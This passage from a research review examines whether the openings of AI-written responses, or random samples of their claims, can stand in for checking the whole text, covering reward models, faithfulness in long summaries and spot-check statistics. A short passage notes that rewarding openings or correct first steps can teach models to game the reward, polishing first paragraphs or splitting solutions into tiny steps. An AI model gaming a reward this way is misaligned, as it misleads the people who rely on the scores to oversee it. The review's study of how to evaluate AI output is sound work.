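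Rashid and colleagues also tested whether training a reward model on openings helps. They used a reward model to guide a language model token by token, scoring the text so far with each of ten possible next tokens. When the reward model had trained only on full summaries, the resulting summaries averaged 1.57 on a separate reward model. When it had also trained on openings, they averaged 2.06. On a dialogue task, the researchers found no significant advantage from training on openings.

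As a related remedy, Sun and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict the expected final score from any point in a response.

Rashid and colleagues also ran a small test with people. They took 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts and cut a quarter of the pairs to 25 percent of their length, a quarter to 50 percent and a quarter to 75 percent. For each pair, two people chose the summary that looked more promising to complete, or declared a tie. The researchers left out the ties and compared the remaining choices with the scores of a reward model trained on full summaries.

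| Part of the summary shown | Agreement between people and reward model |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 50% |
| All | 80% |

People and the reward model agreed no more often than chance until they had the full summaries. These figures are very uncertain because there were only ten pairs at each length. The test also can't show whether the people or the reward model misjudged the openings, because the researchers didn't compare either's choices with people's preferences for the full versions of the same summaries. Summaries are also short, so a quarter of one may be only a few words.

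### Changing the first few words

Wang and colleagues tested whether the opening affects the final score or only correlates with it. They had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, write the first two to eight tokens of each response, and Gemma-2-9B write the rest.

The reward model gave Gemma's own responses an average score of 0.147 and Qwen's an average of 0.151. When Gemma continued from Qwen's first few tokens, the average was 0.150, which closed about three quarters of the gap. The researchers also made Gemma's word choices less random in this condition, but this had almost no effect on the average score.

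In one of their examples, the user asked for an account of a specific event. Gemma refused when it wrote the whole response itself, but gave a detailed account when its response had to begin with "A few years ago". Those four words largely determined whether the user got an answer, but a rater who saw only them would have had almost nothing to judge. So an opening can strongly affect the final score even when it gives a human rater little information.

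Quamar and colleagues studied where in a response searching for better text helps most. Their method generates several candidates for each block, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. They divided 120 candidates among four blocks, giving the most to the first block (64, 32, 16 and 8), the same number to each, or the most to the last block. GPT-4.1 then compared the results with the model's ordinary answers.

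For Mistral-7B on school mathematics problems, the searched answers won 77 percent of comparisons when the search used the most candidates at the start, 74 percent when it used equal numbers throughout, and 63 percent when it used the most at the end. The pattern was similar for most of the other models and tasks, but DeepSeek-7B, for example, did slightly better on the same problems with the most candidates at the end (44 percent) than at the start (43 percent). Quamar and colleagues add that the crucial part of a response may come late, such as a plot twist in a story or the final return statement in a program.

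### From reward models to human raters

Reward models are mainly evidence of how well an opening predicts the final score, not of how well a person would judge the opening. If a model can predict people's preferences between full answers from the first halves alone, those halves must contain the information it used. People shown the same halves might use that information less well, or they might notice things the model missed.

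This reasoning works only when people supplied the preferences. In most of the correlation studies, the same reward model scored both the opening and the full response, so a bias can raise both scores. For example, a reward model that misses a dangerous dose at the end of a confident answer will score both the opening and the whole answer highly, though a doctor would reject it. A bias could also have raised both scores when language models rated science talks.

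A correlation may also weaken once developers rely on it. If they reward a language model for its openings, training can teach the model to write more impressive first paragraphs without improving what follows. Similarly, rewarding correct beginnings taught models to split their solutions into tiny steps.

Cheng and colleagues offer some evidence that a model can imitate people's ratings of very short texts. They had GPT-4o rate response openers from 1 to 5 on whether they made progress towards an answer, stayed on topic, were plausible, read clearly and contained something concrete. The instructions told GPT-4o not to penalise an opener for being short or cut off, so it was judging only the visible text. Ten people each rated ten randomly chosen examples in the same way. Their overall scores and GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.80 and differed by 0.55 points on average.

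The agreement is much closer than Rashid and colleagues found for incomplete summaries, where people had to forecast which summary would turn out better. The two studies used different kinds of model and text, and both were small, so the difference in agreement may not be due to the question people answered. But a model that matches people's ratings of visible text may not match their forecasts. A developer who wants to replace human raters of openings with a model should test it on the same question the raters would have answered.

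## Long summaries checked in part

A developer who can't check every claim in a long response could check its opening or a random sample of its claims. The opening is the worse choice if mistakes tend to come late, but it could still be informative if early mistakes lead to later ones. Summaries of long documents suit this comparison because a checker can check every claim against the source. A summary's faithfulness is how well the source supports its claims.

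### Where unsupported claims fall

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. One model then split each summary sentence into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim. Another model compared every fact with each sentence of the source and estimated how strongly that sentence supported it. Each fact's score was its highest estimate. The researchers divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part.

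For long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, one paper reports average faithfulness scores of 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61 from the first part to the last. Its main text lists these scores under Llama 3.1 8B, but its appendix lists them under GPT-4o mini and gives 0.74, 0.79, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.67 for Llama. The last part is the least faithful in both sets of scores.

If we treat the scores as shares of supported content, the unsupported shares in the first row are 0.24, 0.30, 0.28, 0.31 and 0.39, which add up to 1.52. The first two parts contain 0.54 of that, or about 36 percent, and the second row gives the same percentage. Someone who reads only those two parts leaves about 64 percent of the unsupported content unread, compared with 60 percent on average for someone who reads a random two fifths of the text. Most of the unsupported content they miss is therefore missed because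 they read only two fifths of the text, and little because they read the opening.

The opening also makes the summary look slightly too good, since the first two parts average 0.73 and the whole averages 0.70. For a single summary, this bias is small compared with the chance error from checking only some of the claims. If a summary makes 20 claims and the source supports 14 of them, the score from eight claims picked at random will typically be off by 13 percentage points. Averaging over 100 such summaries reduces the chance error to 1.3 points, but the bias of about three points remains.

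The bias matters more because it differs between models. The table shows the appendix's figures for long Wikipedia summaries, averaged over all eight source lengths.

| Model | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Unsupported content in first two fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 37% |
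| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 43% |

Unlike the other models, Mistral 7B has its lowest average at the start. Someone who read only the first fifth of each summary would rate Qwen and Mistral equally, although Mistral is ahead by 0.11 in the last fifth and by 0.06 overall.

Openings can also mislead a developer trying to improve a model. Yang and colleagues tested four ways to make Llama's summaries of 7,000-token articles more faithful.

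| Method | First fifth | Last fifth | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Summarise the source in chunks, then merge | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Sparse attention (MInference) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama trained on long outputs (LongWriter) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Context-aware word choice (AdaCAD) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Summarising in chunks scores worst of the five methods on the first fifth of the summary, but it ties for the best average. AdaCAD improved every part except the last, which most needed improvement. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

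The decline is less regular outside Wikipedia. In Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token scientific papers from the arXiv repository, the first two fifths held 40 percent of the unsupported content, as they would if it were spread evenly. The scoring software may wrongly give a low score to a fact that combines two source sentences, because it compares the fact with one sentence at a time. The researchers also discarded summaries that repeated whole sentences or paragraphs, which the models often produced when they had to write at length, so real endings may be worse than those scored.

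### Why mistakes come late

Yang and colleagues found that faithfulness in human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, while in Llama's summaries it fell below 0.6 in the final part. They checked the human summaries because summaries usually give the main points first, which might make their endings less faithful no matter who writes them.

Their other explanation is that a model writing a long text relies more and more on its own earlier words and less on the source. They measured attention weights, which govern how strongly one piece of text influences the processing of another. In Llama, the weights for the summary's last sentence were nearly four times those for its first and middle sentences. In Mistral, the weights were similar for all three. This fits the explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't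 establish a cause.

Late mistakes are also common when a model writes from memory. *FActScore* (2023), which checked individual facts in AI-written biographies, found that later facts were less accurate for every model tested. The paper suggests that early facts, such as a person's nationality or profession, appear more often in training data, and that early mistakes may lead to later ones.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested several explanations for why GPT-4o is less accurate in longer responses. In biographies of about 100 words, 94.5 percent of the facts were correct, compared with 90.5 percent in biographies of about 500 words. To test whether the drop came from having more text to keep track of, they had the model write a section on the person's early life before a 200-word section on their career. Making the first section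 longer barely changed the accuracy of the second, which stayed close to 92.5 percent.

Zhao and colleagues then compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with two topics. They conclude that the single-topic text was less accurate mainly because the model ran out of reliable facts and filled the remaining space with less certain ones. This explanation may apply less to summaries, since the model can keep drawing facts from the source.

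Models that describe pictures seem to run out of material in a similar way. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied three such models on 500 photographs in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. When the models mentioned objects that weren't in the photograph, they usually did so late in the description. These invented objects appeared earlier when the models had fewer real objects left to describe, either because the researchers had cropped the photographs to about a third of their area or because the prompt already contained two sentences describing the picture and asked for other details.

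Length alone therefore doesn't determine where mistakes begin. Even if a developer finds that the first 200 words are reliable for one kind of request, they may not be reliable for a request that gives the model less to write about.

### Whether an early mistake leads to later ones

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether correcting an early mistake affects what follows. They collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions. In each answer, a model had stated a wrong fact and built further claims on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later mistake fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent, although the continuations were about as long as before.

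What a model writes first can thus affect how many mistakes follow, which is one reason an opening can be informative about the rest. But the improvement after the correction didn't depend on the inserted fact being true. When Sadi and colleagues inserted a different wrong fact, 61 percent of the continuations contained no mistakes, compared with 55 percent after the correct fact, a difference that chance could explain. The models also gave the right answer to only 2 of the 111 questions when asked again separately, so the original mistakes didn't come from failing to use information the models had.

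Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers chose the answers. They picked answers that contained claims built on a mistake, so a fresh continuation was likely to contain fewer mistakes whatever it started from. Also, 72 of the 111 answers came from one small model.

Zhao and colleagues tried the reverse, changing the first sentence of a biography so that, for example, it gave the wrong date of birth. The rest of the biography was no less accurate (91.2 percent, against 90.8 percent with the original sentence). The two results are compatible because an actor's date of birth has little to do with which films they appeared in, whereas the obscure answers contained claims that depended on the first mistake.

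In the unaltered biographies, the fact after a wrong one was only slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), and there was no detectable link with later facts. However, this measure compares each fact with the average for its own biography, so it leaves out differences between biographies, and *FActScore* found more mistakes in those of lesser-known people. A wrong fact in the opening may be a sign that the model knows little about its subject, even if it doesn't cause later mistakes. How useful that sign is depends on the task and the model, as it does in mathematics, where models often repair early errors.

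Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where a long answer has only one correct form. Placing mistakes early in an answer made later parts less accurate. The accuracy of each part depended more on the accuracy of all the earlier text than on that of the parts just before it. Having more text before a part also lowered its accuracy, but only to a limited extent.

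Mistakes can also carry over from one reply to the next. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of invented information in conversations, measured the share of wrong references in a model's first reply that came up again in later replies. It was 3.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.4 percent for GPT-5 and 20.5 percent for the newer GPT-5.2. All of these models now have successors. Neither study measured how faithfulness changes over a summary, so it remains unclear whether the decline that Yang and colleagues found is as steep in current models.

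### Checking a random half of the claims

*LongEval* tested random samples using people's judgments of 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers, averaging a little over 200 words. The researchers split the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation into small units, often single clauses. Three annotators judged whether the source supported each unit, and a summary's score was the share of supported units. These scores varied less between annotators than ratings of whole summaries did, with average standard deviations of 7.8 and 14.0 points out of 100, respectively.

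To test whether fewer judgments would be enough, the researchers kept a random fraction of each annotator's judgments and recalculated the scores. With half the judgments, the scores ranked the summaries much as the full set did. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, had a 95 percent interval of 0.78 to 0.89. The paper's abstract gives only the upper figure. If no scores are tied, a tau of 0.78 means that about 89 percent of pairs of summaries come out in the same order, and a tau of 0.89 means about 94 percent.

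Halving the judgments still left about 88 percent of the units with at least one judgment, because each of the three annotators checked a different random half of each summary. The researchers report that this worked better than giving all three the same units. A developer who pays only one person to check half of each summary can expect a lower tau.

The full scores also included the judgments that the researchers kept, which inflates the agreement. The annotators had also judged every unit before the researchers discarded half the results, and someone who checked only half the units might know the source and the summary less well.

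Checking half the units would also save less than half the time. In a related experiment without highlighted hints, annotators took a median of 116 seconds per unit for the first five units of a summary but 41 seconds per unit overall, because they became familiar with the source as they went. Almost all the annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source first. The smaller sample also increased the standard deviation between annotators by 30 to 40 percent. For the biomedical papers, annotators who judged 30 percent of the units or fewer agreed less closely than those who rated whole summaries.

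The researchers studied summaries with plenty of errors, and they warn that partial checks may miss problems in summaries with very few. Suppose two summaries each make 20 claims, one has twice as many flawed claims as the other, and a perfect checker reads ten random claims from each.

| Flawed claims in the two summaries | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 85% | 11% | 4% |
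| 2 and 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% |

As models make fewer mistakes, checking a random half of each summary becomes less useful for telling which of two summaries is better. The tau from 2023 may therefore be too high for summaries by current models.

*LongEval* didn't test scoring summaries from their openings. But the researchers released their judgments, so anyone could compare scores from the first half of each summary with scores from a random half without hiring annotators.

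### The chance of missing every flaw

Finding flaws is harder than ranking summaries. If m of a summary's N claims are flawed and a checker reads n of them at random, the chance that the checker sees none of the flaws is

P(miss all) = C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

If 3 of the 20 claims in a summary are flawed, a reader who checks ten at random has about a 10.5 percent chance of missing all three, because 19,448 of the 184,756 possible samples contain none of them.

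| Claims read out of 20 | Chance of missing a single flaw | Chance of missing all three flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 15 | 25% | 1% |

These chances are the same wherever the flaws are. Someone who reads only the first ten claims, however, will miss all three flaws unless at least one is among those ten. If flaws become more common through the text, as the Wikipedia scores suggest, that reader will miss all three roughly 15 percent of the time. That is only moderately worse than with a random sample, but to rely on that figure, the developer would have to know that the model follows this pattern.

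A checker can also spread the sample across the summary, for example by reading two random claims from each fifth. If all three flaws are among the four claims in the last fifth, the checker will see at least one. If they are in three different fifths, the chance of missing all of them is 12.5 percent, slightly higher than with an ordinary random sample.

People can read a flawed claim and still miss the flaw. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists with PhD-level knowledge check claims in long AI-written research reports in the specialists' own fields. The researchers hid among these some claims whose correct labels they already knew, and the specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. About four fifths of the hidden claims were flawed, which implies that the specialists caught between 51 and 76 percent of the flawed ones.

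Suppose a checker notices 60 percent of the flaws in the text they read. If three of 20 claims are flawed, a checker who reads all 20 has a 6 percent chance of missing every flaw, and one who reads a random ten has a 33 percent chance. The specialists did much better when they reviewed evidence from AI checkers that disagreed with the existing labels. After four rounds, they judged 90.9 percent of the hidden claims correctly.

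A single report can contain hundreds of claims, and checking one can take hours, so Huang and colleagues selected 40 claims per report. They favoured claims that were important and likely to be wrong, rather than using the opening or a simple random sample. This is a sensible way to look for serious flaws, but the sample will probably contain a higher share of flawed claims than the whole report.

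A model's own confidence may not show developers which claims to check. Amit and colleagues found that confidence often didn't distinguish correct from incorrect items when the items were individual matrix entries, although it was more informative for whole lines. Reasoning before answering made models more accurate but made their confidence a worse guide to which parts were wrong.

### Labels for whole summaries and current practice

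People can also mislabel a summary after checking all of it. Researchers usually call a summary faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people's labels follow this rule. They had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four well-known datasets. They checked whether people's labels for whole summaries matched the lowest sentence score, as the rule requires, or the average.

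In two of the datasets, the average score matched people's labels better than the lowest score did for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. In one dataset, the largest model's average scores correlated with people's labels at 0.47, and its lowest scores at 0.39. People therefore seem to accept some summaries that are mostly right.

Depending on the dataset, between 2 and 40 percent of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models classified as unfaithful. A human reviewer checked 78 of these sentences and agreed that 61 were unfaithful. If a summary with such an error has a sound opening, a good rating based on the opening alone will match the label even though the label is wrong.

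Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long AI-written texts. Among papers that gave these details, the median number of samples was 170 and the most common number of annotators was three. Only 22 percent of the papers described any procedure for ensuring annotation quality. About half included their guidelines for annotators, so readers of the other half may be unable to tell whether annotators had to check every claim.

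None of the papers used a power analysis, which estimates how many samples researchers need to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose 10 percent of one model's summaries contain a flaw and 15 percent of another's do. Perfect checkers who read 170 summaries from each model in full would have a 29 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If each flawed summary has one flaw and the checkers read a random half of every summary, the chance falls to about 16 percent.
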